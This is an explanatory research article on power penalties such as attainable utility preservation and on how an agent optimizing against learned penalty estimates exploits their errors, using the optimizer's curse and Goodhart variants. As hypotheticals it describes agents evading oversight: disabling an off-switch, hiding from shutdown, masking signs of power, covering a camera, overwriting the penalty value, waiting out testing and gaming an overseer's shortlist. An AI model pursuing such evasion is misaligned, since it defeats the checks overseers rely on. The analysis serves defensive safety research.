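# How optimizing against learned estimates of an AI system's power exploits their errors

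## Power penalties and the learned estimates they use

A power penalty is an amount subtracted from an AI agent's task reward for actions that change how much the agent could achieve. Designers add it hoping the agent will do its task without also acquiring resources, access or protection from shutdown. Calculating the penalty exactly requires knowing the most the agent could achieve after each possible action. Nobody can compute this outside tiny simulated worlds, so designers use a learned estimate, which contains errors. The agent can therefore score well by choosing actions that bring little power or actions that bring more power than estimated.

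### States, rewards and Q-functions

Work on power penalties mostly uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards. At each step, the agent takes an action a in the current state s of the world and receives a reward R(s, a), and the world moves to a new state, possibly at random. If the probability of each new state depends only on the current state and action, researchers call the set-up a Markov decision process. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A reward t steps away has weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that discounting by γ can be read as assuming a 1 − γ chance that the interaction ends at the next step.

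A Q-function gives, for each pair of state and action, the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows some policy afterwards. If the later policy is the best possible one, the result is the optimal Q-function Q\*, which satisfies Bellman's equation:

Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q\*(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and E is the average over possible next states. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards.

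In an example adapted from the survey, a corridor has three cells, one above the other, with an exit at each end. Only entering the bottom exit gives a reward, which is 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Stepping down is worth 1 from the bottom cell, 0.9 from the middle cell and 0.81 from the top cell, because each extra step delays the reward. Stepping up from the top cell leads out of the top exit and is worth 0. The agent can also do nothing, an action called a no-op and written ∅. Waiting for one step in the top cell is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729.

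An agent's attainable utility for a reward function is the maximum total discounted reward it could collect from a given state if it pursued that function. In the top cell, it is 0.81.

### Power, and why designers might penalize it

Attainable utility measures an agent's ability to achieve one goal. Power, as Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define it, is the ability to achieve a wide range of them. Their formula averages attainable utility, written V\*, over a distribution of reward functions:

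POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[ V\*(s) − R(s) ]

The subtraction removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer control, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A dead end, where the agent must stay forever, has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle permanently in either of two places has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

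The case for penalizing power starts from the observation that power helps with almost any goal. A stock example, repeated in Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), is that an agent cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a version of the claim: in environments with certain symmetries, including many where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. Their theorems describe optimal policies, though, and a trained agent may be far from optimal.

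Philosophers dispute how broadly the argument applies. Gallow and Thorstad find the existing support for it inadequate. Tarsney discusses both critics and concludes that the argument contains some truth but may be less predictive than its proponents suppose, because ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing something about its final goals. The prediction is firmer for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. A designer can want a power penalty without settling this dispute, as long as gaining power would help with the task at hand. The ranking problem matters more for the penalty's design, because any single number for power depends on the goals one averages over. Turner and colleagues note that a distribution concentrated on goals that reward reaching a dead end gives that dead end maximal POWER.

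An older measure, empowerment, does not depend on the agent's goals. It is the capacity, in bits, of the channel from an agent's actions to future states. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) draw this contrast in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) considered penalizing empowerment but saw that this would not quite work without changes, because a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses counts as only one bit.

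### The AUP penalty

The best-developed penalty on attainable utility is attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed in *Conservative Agency* (2019) as a guard against side effects. They worried that designers would misspecify a reward function and correct it only after the agent had done serious damage, such as breaking a factory's expensive equipment. They therefore wanted the agent to preserve its ability to pursue other reward functions, in the hope that this would also preserve its ability to pursue the correct one.

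The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions besides the task reward R. These can be random, and the correct reward need not be among them. Each has an auxiliary Q-function Qᵢ, which gives the attainable utility for that reward function after an action. The penalty adds up how far an action moves these values from where doing nothing would leave them:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

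The size of this sum depends on the arbitrary units of the auxiliary rewards, so the method divides it by a second quantity. When the auxiliary rewards are positive, the designer can use the total ability to pursue them after doing nothing:

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The agent then maximizes, over time, the full AUP reward:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

The penalty weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the task reward R. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as how strongly the designer suspects that R is wrong.

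The corridor can serve as a worked example, with the reward for the bottom exit as the only auxiliary reward and a key card in the top cell. The card opens a side door that leads straight to the bottom exit. A guard will collect the card at the end of the current step, so the agent can take it only during this step.

| Action in the top cell | Auxiliary Q-value | PENALTY | PENALTY / SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
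| Do nothing | 0.729 | 0 | 0 |
| Step down | 0.81 | 0.081 | 0.11 |
| Take the key card | 0.9 | 0.171 | 0.23 |
| Leave by the wrong exit | 0 | 0.729 | 1 |

AUP penalizes both taking the card, which is a gain in power, and leaving by the wrong exit, which is a total loss of it. Although the method is meant to preserve options, it penalizes gains to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. Suppose that doing nothing would lead to the agent's deactivation. Hiding from its operators would then raise every auxiliary Q-value compared with the no-op, so if AUP penalized only decreases, the agent could hide without penalty. AUP penalizes decreases too because the agent could otherwise wreck the equipment without penalty. Penalizing the absolute change covers both cases and also links the side-effect penalty to power. A sum of absolute changes is never smaller than the change in the sum, so an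 action that raises the agent's total attainable utility across the auxiliary set incurs a penalty at least as large as that gain.

AUP uses the no-op as its point of comparison because two simpler baselines create bad incentives. Comparing the present with the starting state penalizes changes the agent didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands, and can reward the agent for stopping them. The other baseline is the world as it would have been had the agent never acted. Under this baseline, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt keeps incurring a penalty for as long as the vase stays whole, so it does best to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. AUP instead makes a new comparison between acting and doing nothing at every step, so it counts each action only once and never penalizes doing nothing.

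Turner and colleagues point out that this comparison can underestimate how much power an action gives the agent. Suppose operators will shut an agent down unless it disables an off-switch within two steps, and its auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it stays on. Disabling the switch at the first step lets it collect that reward indefinitely, which is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their default γ of 0.996. But the penalty is only 1, because after a no-op the agent could still disable the switch one step later and lose almost nothing. They propose using a model of the world to compare longer sequences of steps. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) notes another limitation: AUP quantifies what an action forecloses from the agent's perspective and does not measure what humans can do.

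### Exact and estimated penalties

Those are faults in the penalty's definition, and they would remain if a designer knew every auxiliary Q-function perfectly. Estimation adds a separate fault.

If a designer knows the probability of every transition and can list every state, value iteration yields the optimal Q-functions to any desired accuracy. It starts from a guess and repeatedly replaces each state's value with the right-hand side of Bellman's equation. Each sweep through the states shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ, so at a γ of 0.996, cutting the error a thousandfold can take about 1,700 sweeps. This is practical in a gridworld, a toy environment with a few dozen states. But the number of states multiplies with every new feature of the world, and SafeLife, a test environment built on Conway's Game of Life, has billions. In most realistic settings, the designer doesn't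 know the transition probabilities either.

The usual substitute is Q-learning, in which the agent learns from the transitions it happens to experience. After moving from s to s′ it adjusts its estimate by

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ R(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where α is the size of the adjustment. The target of this update contains the estimate itself, so an error in the value of one state can spread to the states that lead to it. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues prove that the AUP penalty converges to its exact value under Q-learning. They also bound the gap along the way: if no auxiliary Q-value is off by more than δ, then with n auxiliary rewards PENALTY is off by at most 2nδ. The proof assumes finitely many states and unlimited exploration. In SafeLife, a neural network has to guess the values of states it has never met, and Turner, Ratzlaff and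 Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, say outright that the learned Q-function "is a stand-in" for the optimal one.

The exact penalty, P, is computed from the true optimal auxiliary Q-functions, before scaling by λ. The estimated penalty, P̂, is the same quantity computed from learned Q-functions. The agent acts on R − λP̂. The underestimation, P − P̂, is positive when an action changes the agent's power more than P̂ indicates.

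In the key card example, the exact penalty is 0.23. Suppose the agent rarely took the card in training, and its learned Q-value for taking it is 0.75 when it should be 0.9. The estimated penalty is then (0.75 − 0.729)/0.729, or 0.03, which is too low by 0.21. If taking the card earns 0.1 in task reward and λ is 0.67, the action scores −0.06 for that step under the exact penalty and +0.08 under the estimate. Doing nothing scores 0 under both, so the error makes taking the card score higher than doing nothing, when the penalty should have deterred it. An inflated SCALE would also lower P̂, because SCALE is in the denominator.

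All of this also applies to penalties other than AUP. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a way to estimate the empowerment of language model agents from text records of their behaviour, averaging over the states that the agent's policy encounters. A penalty based on this estimate would also have a P and a P̂.

An agent can come to act on P̂ in two ways. One is planning, in which the agent uses a model of the world to search over sequences of actions and picks the one with the best score. Most of the planners in *Conservative Agency* looked nine steps ahead with five possible actions at each step, which gives almost two million sequences. They had perfect models of their gridworlds but took their auxiliary Q-values from a learning agent, so any error in their scores came from the penalty. The other way is to train a policy on the penalized reward. In SafeLife,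 Turner and colleagues trained the auxiliary Q-network for a million steps and then froze it. They then trained the agent against it for 3.9 million steps with proximal policy optimization, an algorithm that repeatedly makes better-scoring actions more likely. The resulting agent, a penalized policy, need not compare plans when it acts, because training has already favored the actions that score well.

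Both routes select for a high score and so, other things equal, for a low P̂. This optimization pressure on P̂ grows as a planner compares more plans or as training runs longer. A designer can watch P̂ fall but usually can't compute P, and it is an open question whether P falls too.

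## Why minimizing an estimated penalty selects underestimates

Estimates that are right on average for every available action can still be too favorable, on average, for the action the agent chooses. Decision analysts proved this for business choices, where the chosen option's value is overestimated. The same reasoning applies to power penalties with the sign reversed, so the chosen action's penalty is underestimated. This is one mechanism behind Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimizes it.

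### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers a decision maker choosing among n options with true values μ₁ to μₙ. A true value is the figure an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. The decision maker has only estimates, V₁ to Vₙ, and takes the option with the highest one. The paper assumes that the estimates are unbiased, meaning that if analysts repeated the study many times, the errors for any given option would average zero. It proves that the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value. The average gap between the two is called the expected disappointment.

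Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let c be the chosen option and b the one that is truly best. Then

V_c − μ_c ≥ V_c − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The first inequality holds because μ_b is at least as large as μ_c, and the second because c has the highest estimate. The estimates don't affect which option is truly best, so the error on b averages zero. The error on c therefore averages at least zero.

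Smith and Winkler's first example has three options, each worth exactly 0, whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations, and it grows as options are added. No choice is a mistake, because the options are equally good. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse is over-optimism about the chosen option and that the decision itself may be sound.

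When the options differ in value, the disappointment shrinks, because the best option wins more often and its own estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler illustrated this with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, but their simulation contained an error. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives larger figures:

| Separation Δ | Disappointment as first printed | Corrected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
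|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The wrong figures still circulate, and Ben-Haim's notes reprint them. The correction matters because the curse keeps almost two thirds of its full size at a separation of 1.0, whereas the original figures suggested that it nearly vanishes once options differ by a standard deviation or two.

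### A safe action against twenty risky ones

An agent with a power penalty ranks actions by an estimated score, Ĵ = R − λP̂, but the designer wants it to rank them by J = R − λP. If the agent knows the task reward R exactly, the score is too high by λ(P − P̂), the penalty weight times the underestimate. So if P̂ is unbiased for every action, Smith and Winkler's theorem implies that the chosen action's estimated penalty is, on average, too low or at best correct. A reader's comment under Gelman's post gives a familiar example, in which a contract goes to the lowest bidder, who has probably underestimated the cost of the work.

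How much harm this does depends on the alternatives. Suppose λ = 1 and an agent has one safe action, with a reward of 1.0 and an exactly known penalty of 0.2, for a score of 0.8. The agent also has 20 risky actions, each with a reward of 1.5 and a true penalty of 2.0, for a true score of −0.5. The estimated penalty of each risky action has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.8.

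A risky action looks better than the safe one if its estimated penalty is below 0.7. That takes an underestimate of more than 1.3, or 1.625 standard deviations, which has a probability of 5.2%. The chance that at least one of the 20 risky actions looks better is 1 − (1 − 0.052)²⁰, or about 66%. In those cases, the agent picks an action with a true score of −0.5 over the safe one, whose true score is 0.8. The action it picks has an estimated penalty of about 0.3 on average, so it looks about as harmless as the safe one to a designer reading the estimates.

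The effect appears even with a single risky action. The agent would take it only 5.2% of the time, but when it did, the action's estimated penalty would be too low by 1.6 on average. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same pattern for AI systems that modify themselves and keep the changes that a test shows to be improvements. If a change does harm of size e and the test's noise has a standard deviation of e, the test is right on average across all such changes but overstates the effect of those that pass by an average of 1.53e. A filter that lets through very few harmful actions can therefore be badly wrong about the ones it does let through.

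Raising the penalty weight λ has a limited effect because it multiplies the errors as well as the penalties. In the example, the agent chooses a risky action whenever at least one has an estimated penalty below 0.2 + 0.5/λ. Doubling λ lowers the chance of this from 66% to 41%, and no value of λ brings it below 22%. If doing nothing were also an option, with a penalty of exactly zero, a very large λ would usually make the agent do nothing, leaving the task undone. But about 12% of the time, at least one risky action would have an estimated penalty below zero, and the agent would then take a risky action however large λ was.

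The self-driving planner in *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) generates 135 candidate maneuvers at a time and scores each by its predicted return minus a learned penalty for collisions. This penalty enters the score in the same way a power penalty would. The paper proves that if the model is unbiased for every candidate, the planner's average disappointment, the amount by which it overestimates its choice, is at least as large as its average loss from not choosing the truly best candidate. In the 20-action example, the average underestimation is 1.13 and the average loss is 0.85, counting the cases in which the safe action wins.

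### How AUP's formula changes the errors

Even if every auxiliary Q-value estimate is unbiased, the estimated AUP penalty is biased because it takes an absolute value. With a single auxiliary reward and no scaling, let d be the true difference between Q(s, a) and Q(s, ∅), and let e be the error in its estimate, with standard deviation σ. The exact penalty is |d| and the estimated penalty is |d + e|. For a harmless action, d is 0 and the estimated penalty is |e|, so errors in either direction raise it. If the errors are normally distributed, it averages about 0.8σ. For an action that changes the agent's power by many times σ, positive and negative errors cancel and the estimated penalty averages close to |d|.

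Noise therefore narrows the gap between harmless and dangerous actions. With σ = 0.8, a true penalty of 0.2 has an average estimate of 0.66, while a true penalty of 2.0 has an average estimate of 2.00, so the gap falls from 1.8 to 1.35. If the safe action's penalty in the example were estimated this way, its average score would drop from 0.8 to 0.34, and a smaller underestimate would be enough for a risky action to beat it. Doing nothing has a penalty of exactly zero however bad the estimates are, so noise also pushes the agent toward inaction. AUP estimates can thus be too high for most actions and still too low for the one the agent picks.

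If the learned Q-function overrates a state by the same amount whatever the agent does there, subtracting Q(s, ∅) from Q(s, a) removes the error. More generally, as Smith and Winkler describe, the disappointment is smaller when errors are more positively correlated across options. Chen, Wang and Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, build a learning method that uses this cancellation. They run a simulator once for each possible first action, with the same random events and later actions in every run, and train a network only on the differences between the outcomes. On four simulated control tasks with added background variation that the agent could not influence, this ranked actions better than networks trained to predict the whole future. They did not test a power penalty, but AUP also needs a difference between actions from the same state.

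Averaging over auxiliary rewards removes other errors. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), treats the auxiliary rewards as a random sample and the penalty as an estimate of the average change over the whole distribution they come from. A larger sample makes that estimate more precise. It also dilutes errors in the individual Q-functions, as long as they are independent. With n auxiliary rewards whose errors have a standard deviation of σ and a pairwise correlation of ρ, the error of the average has the variance

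σ² · [ ρ + (1 − ρ)/n ]

Suppose the error for each auxiliary reward in the 20-action example has a standard deviation of 0.8. If the agent averages over 30 rewards with independent errors, it almost never picks a risky action. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of picking one is 21%, and adding more rewards never brings it below 19%.

Correlated errors are a more realistic assumption than independent ones. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues update every auxiliary Q-function on the same transitions, so an action the agent seldom tries is poorly estimated for all the auxiliary rewards. Averaging doesn't remove the inflation caused by taking absolute values either, because every term is biased upward. For a harmless action, the average of 30 independent terms has the same expected value as a single term, 0.8σ, but varies less.

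SCALE, the divisor in the AUP penalty, is a sum of estimated Q-values for doing nothing. An error shared by all actions in a state cancels in PENALTY but stays in SCALE. If the error is an overestimate, it shrinks the scaled penalty. Suppose the agent in the corridor example overestimates the Q-values of doing nothing and of taking the key card by 0.5 each. PENALTY for taking the card is still 0.171, but SCALE rises from 0.729 to 1.229, so the scaled penalty falls from 0.23 to 0.14. With a task reward of 0.1 and a λ of 0.67, taking the card now scores slightly more than doing nothing.

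One reason to expect this error is that Q-learning's update uses the maximum of several estimated values in the next state. By Smith and Winkler's argument, the maximum of noisy, unbiased estimates is too high on average. SCALE is the same for every action in a state, so overestimating it works like lowering λ in that state. An agent that plans several steps ahead can gain by going through states where SCALE is too high.

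### When the errors are small everywhere

None of this matters much if every error is small. Suppose that P̂ differs from P by at most ε for every available option. Let b be the option with the highest true score J, and c the option the agent chooses because it has the highest estimated score Ĵ. The loss from choosing c splits into three parts:

J(b) − J(c) = [J(b) − Ĵ(b)] + [Ĵ(b) − Ĵ(c)] + [Ĵ(c) − J(c)]

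The first and last brackets are each at most λε, because a true score and an estimated score differ only by λ times the error in the penalty. The middle bracket is zero or negative, because c has the highest estimated score. The loss is therefore at most 2λε, however many options the agent compares and however the errors are distributed.

Qu and colleagues prove a sharper version that depends only on the errors on b and c. For a power penalty, the loss is at most λ times the sum of two terms, which are how much the chosen option's penalty is underestimated and how much the best option's penalty is overestimated. If the best option is to do nothing, AUP gives it a penalty of exactly zero, so only the first term remains.

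The guarantee can be weak even when the Q-functions are good. In the top cell of the corridor, the scaled penalty for the key card should be 0.23, but errors of up to 0.05 in each auxiliary Q-value can put it anywhere between 0.09 and 0.40. Across the actions in that cell, ε is about 0.16, so with a λ of 0.67 the permitted loss is 0.22, more than twice the task reward at stake, which is 0.1. The bound is also larger when the options are whole policies instead of single actions, because errors of up to ε at every step can reach a discounted total of ε/(1 − γ), or 250ε at the default discount factor in *Conservative Agency*.

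Designers rarely know the largest error. If they have correct values to compare with, they can measure the average error on test data, but a small average does not rule out a large error on the action the agent picks. If an action makes up one in a thousand test records, its penalty can be too low by 10 while adding only 0.01 to the average absolute error. If an action is missing from the data, its error does not affect the average and could be any size.

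A version of an example in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that a model can have a small average error and still be badly wrong about the option it selects. The benefit of a treatment rises in a straight line with the dose until it peaks at a dose of 0.99, then falls to zero at a dose of 1. An analyst has unlimited data on evenly spread doses and fits a straight line through the origin. The mean squared error is only 0.3% of the squared peak benefit. But the fitted line is highest at a dose of 1, where it predicts 99.5% of the peak benefit and the actual benefit is zero. Fitting a second model to fresh data is a common safeguard, but here it gives the same line and therefore the same mistake.

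They also simulated placing refugees in cities, with outcomes set so that no assignment could raise expected employment above that of random placement. When methods used a predictive model to optimize assignments and then such a model to evaluate them, the estimated gains were still around 60%. Their study concerns predicted benefits, but a penalty estimate that is too low in a small part of the data would mislead an agent in the same way. One of their explanations is especially relevant to penalties. Standard techniques against overfitting pull a model's estimates toward zero where data are scarce, which produces underestimates when the model predicts a penalty directly.

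### Bayesian shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with what one believed beforehand. They call this "disciplined skepticism." The designer needs a prior, which is a distribution of plausible true penalties before any estimate comes in, and an error model, which describes how far the estimates tend to stray. If both are normal distributions, with a prior mean m, a prior standard deviation τ and an error standard deviation s, the corrected penalty is

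P̃ = m + b · (P̂ − m), where b = τ²/(τ² + s²)

*SAGE* (2026), which presents a method for improving language-model prompts, uses this formula to correct the measured gains of the prompts it selects. The formula barely moves a precise estimate toward the prior mean, but it moves a noisy one most of the way there. If the prior and the error model are right, P̃ is the expected true penalty given all the estimates. The agent chooses from those same estimates, so its choice adds no information about the true penalty, and the expected disappointment is zero.

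Shrinkage doesn't change which option looks best if all the estimates share a prior and are equally noisy, because it moves them all toward the same value and leaves their order intact. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best correction depends on whether the decision maker wants to pick the best option or estimate its value. In the 20-action example, shrinkage can change the agent's choice because the agent knows the safe action's penalty exactly but has only noisy estimates for the risky actions. The table below applies the formula to the risky actions with a prior standard deviation of 0.4.

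| Designer's assumptions about the risky actions | b | Chance that the agent picks one |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 66% |
| Prior mean 2.0, error 0.8 (both right) | 0.2 | Practically 0 |
| Prior mean 2.0, error 0.2 (error too small) | 0.8 | 35% |
| Prior mean 0.4, error 0.8 (prior too low) | 0.2 | Over 99% |

The last row shows an easy mistake that gives worse results than leaving the estimates uncorrected. A designer might take the prior from the actions in the training data, most of which are harmless. Shrinkage then lowers high estimated penalties as if they were probably noise, so an average risky action, with an estimate of 2.0, ends up at 0.72.

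The post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends the Bayesian remedy, but readers objected in the comments that it isn't obvious which prior to use. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025), a paper about online experiments at Meta, suggests that selection makes Bayesian estimates especially sensitive to the prior. An expanded version by Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) adjusts the amount of shrinkage to each experiment, which in their tests reduced bias even when the modeling assumptions were substantially wrong.

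One can also avoid writing down a prior. *SAGE* cites Tweedie's formula, which calculates the correction for normally distributed errors from s and the overall distribution of the estimates:

E[P | P̂] = P̂ + s² · (d/dP̂) log f(P̂)

Here f is the density of the estimated penalties. It rises in the lower tail, so the formula increases unusually low penalties, as a designer would want. But f has to be estimated from the kinds of actions the agent will consider, and it has to be accurate in the tail, where there are few examples.

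Companies can learn a prior and an error model from a long record of past experiments. A designer of power penalties has no comparable record, because exact penalties are available only in tiny simulated worlds. The designer also can't find s just by refitting the estimator and measuring how much its answers vary. In Bastani and colleagues' dosage example, every fit gives the same wrong line, so the apparent s is zero, b is 1, and shrinkage does not change the error.

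## Four Goodhart effects on a learned penalty

The analyst in Bastani and colleagues' dosage example had unlimited data and still picked the dose at which the fitted line was most wrong. So noise is only one way that optimizing an estimate can make it misleading. The general observation is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about monetary policy that any pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known paraphrase is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

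The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky combined Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse and called the result Goodhart's curse. An agent that searches hard for a high value of a proxy tends to find places where the proxy exceeds the true goal, even if the proxy is right on average everywhere. A penalized agent's search favors plans for which the exact penalty P exceeds the learned estimate P̂. It also favors plans that bring more power than P reflects, because P is itself a proxy, computed from a limited set of auxiliary rewards.

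Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who wants a high value of some goal but can act only on a metric. They say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization makes the statistical relationship between the two collapse, and they distinguish four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. With a power penalty, the designer is the regulator, the goal is a low P and the metric is a low P̂. Manheim and Garrabrant don't discuss power penalties, so the cases here are constructed.

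### Regressional: noise in the estimate

In the regressional variant, selecting for a high metric also selects for the difference between the metric and the goal. In the simplest model, the metric is the goal plus normally distributed noise. An agent with noisy auxiliary Q-values fits this model, as in the example of one safe action and 20 risky ones.

A designer can check for regressional error by training a second estimator on fresh data from the same source and applying it to the plan the agent chose. If the first estimate was low because of noise, the second will be right on average. If the two agree, as in the dosage example, any remaining error has another cause.

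The essay *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that this variant isn't Goodhart's law. Someone who picks basketball players by height won't get the best ones, but taller players are still better on average, so height is as good a measure as before. This objection holds if a lower P̂ always indicates a lower P on average, but it fails when some estimates are much noisier than others. In the 20-action example, an estimate of 0.1 indicates a higher P on average than an estimate of 0.2 does, because only a risky action can have an estimate of 0.1.

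### Extremal: plans outside the familiar range

In the extremal variant, selection pushes the system into states where the metric and the goal are related differently than in the states the designer observed. One possible cause, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, is that the estimator has learned an approximation that is good only near its training data. Suppose a warehouse robot can take control of other machines, and the exact penalty for controlling k of them is 0.1k + 0.01k², because machines can do things together that none can do alone. The training data cover one to three machines, and the best-fitting straight line is off by at most 0.007 in that range. For 20 machines, the line gives a penalty of 2.8, but the exact penalty is 6.0.

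The true relationship can also be different in the new region, which they call a change in regime. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument was built for. Auxiliary rewards can have the same problem. Suppose the robot's auxiliary rewards all depend on where the boxes in its own warehouse are. Among ordinary plans, those that bring more power, such as taking a faster forklift, also make the robot better at moving boxes. But once it can put any box anywhere almost instantly, its attainable utility for these rewards can hardly rise further, so taking over a second warehouse adds almost nothing to the penalty. In this case the exact penalty fails too, so learning the Q-functions perfectly would not help.

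Restricting the agent to plans like those in the data removes extremal error but not regressional error, because even familiar plans have noisy estimates.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, consider the extremal variant especially worrying because it may not appear under weak optimization. They also doubt that a Bayesian prior offers much protection once an agent has optimized its plans to look good under that prior. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in language models trained on learned rewards. Early in training, the learned reward tracks quality. Strong optimization then pushes the model toward outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the learned reward no longer tracks quality.

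### Causal: changing the signs of power

In the causal variant, the metric and the goal were correlated in the data, but intervening to change the metric doesn't change the goal. For example, an estimator might be trained on logs of AI agents working in a company's network. Agents that controlled more servers sent more traffic, so the estimator uses traffic as one sign of power. An agent can then lower its estimated penalty by compressing its messages while keeping all its servers.

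Even a well-trained estimator can depend on such signs, because they reduce prediction error when the direct evidence is noisy. Suppose P has a standard deviation of 1, and the estimator has two readings of it, one direct and one based on traffic, with independent errors that each have a variance of 1. The best linear prediction gives each reading a weight of 1/3, so if the agent lowers the traffic reading by 3 without changing its power, P̂ falls by 1. If the direct reading had an error variance of only 0.1, the weight on traffic would be 1/12, and the same change would lower P̂ by 0.25.

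*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates this problem for a reward model. In the simulated data, a hidden factor affects both the quality and the length of answers, but human preference depends only on quality. The reward model gets an exact measure of length and a noisy measure of quality, so it learns to reward length, and padding an answer raises its score. A statistical correction for length reduces the weight on length to about zero. To use this correction on a power penalty, the designer would have to know in advance which signs of power an agent might manipulate.

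Compressing messages is an intermediary intervention in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, because traffic lies on the causal path from power to the estimate. An agent could also set the metric directly, for instance by overwriting the stored value of P̂. Or it could act on a shared cause of power and traffic. If permissions are such a cause and every agent cuts its permissions to the minimum, the remaining differences in power come from other sources, such as skill at persuading staff, and traffic no longer reflects those differences.

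A designer can check for causal error by comparing selection with intervention. Agents in logs selected for low traffic have less power on average, but making an agent reduce only its traffic lowers P̂ without reducing the agent's power.

### Adversarial: modeling the estimator

In the adversarial variant, an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's causes the collapse. Taken literally, this definition covers every agent that exploits a power penalty to earn more task reward. Manheim and Garrabrant call such cases cobra effects, after a perhaps apocryphal story in which British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding the snakes. In their model, the agent's new goal is the sum of its old goal and the regulator's metric. This sum has the same form as R − λP̂.

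Here it is more useful to define adversarial Goodhart more narrowly, as an agent using its own model of the estimator to pick plans whose power the estimator will underrate. Such an agent still relies on noise, unfamiliar situations or manipulated signs of power. Manheim similarly argues, in reply to *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, that failures involving several agents are single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

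An agent that knows how the estimator works can find its errors faster than one that compares random plans. If the estimator badly underestimates the power gained from one plan in a million, a planner that compares 1,000 random plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan. An agent that knows that the estimator counts only servers registered in the agent's own name can, without any search, register them under another name.

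To test for this, a designer can run two copies of the agent, tell only one of them how the estimator works, and let both score the same number of plans. If the informed copy chooses plans with larger underestimates, the excess is adversarial. Finding no excess would be only weak evidence of safety because, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, an adversary has reason to wait until testing is over.

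An agent can also exploit a selection that someone else makes. Manheim and Garrabrant model this as Campbell's law. Suppose an agent draws up a shortlist of plans and an overseer picks the one with the lowest P̂. The agent can fill the list with plans it favors that P̂ penalizes too little and plans it disfavors that P̂ penalizes too much. The overseer will then tend to pick a plan the agent favors, even if P̂ was unrelated to the agent's preferences across all possible plans.

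Demski and Garrabrant expect the variants to appear in roughly this order as optimization gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. A designer who tests a penalty on a weak planner may therefore learn about little besides noise.

### A covered camera fits two variants

Suppose an estimator judges power from a camera image, and the agent covers the lens. This looks like extremal Goodhart if the training data contain no blank images. It also looks like causal Goodhart, because covering the lens changes the image but not the agent's power. Demski and Garrabrant find the same ambiguity when an agent takes control of whatever supplies its reward. They leave open whether that case is one of the four variants, a fifth, or something else.

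In the camera case, the designer can separate the two parts of the error by adding blank images from random camera faults to the training data. Suppose the exact penalty averaged 0.2 during those faults. The estimator then correctly learns to estimate 0.2 for these images. But the agent covers the lens only when it is about to do something with a penalty of 2.0, so the estimate is still too low by 1.8. The new data removes the extremal part of the error, because blank images are now familiar, but leaves the causal part.

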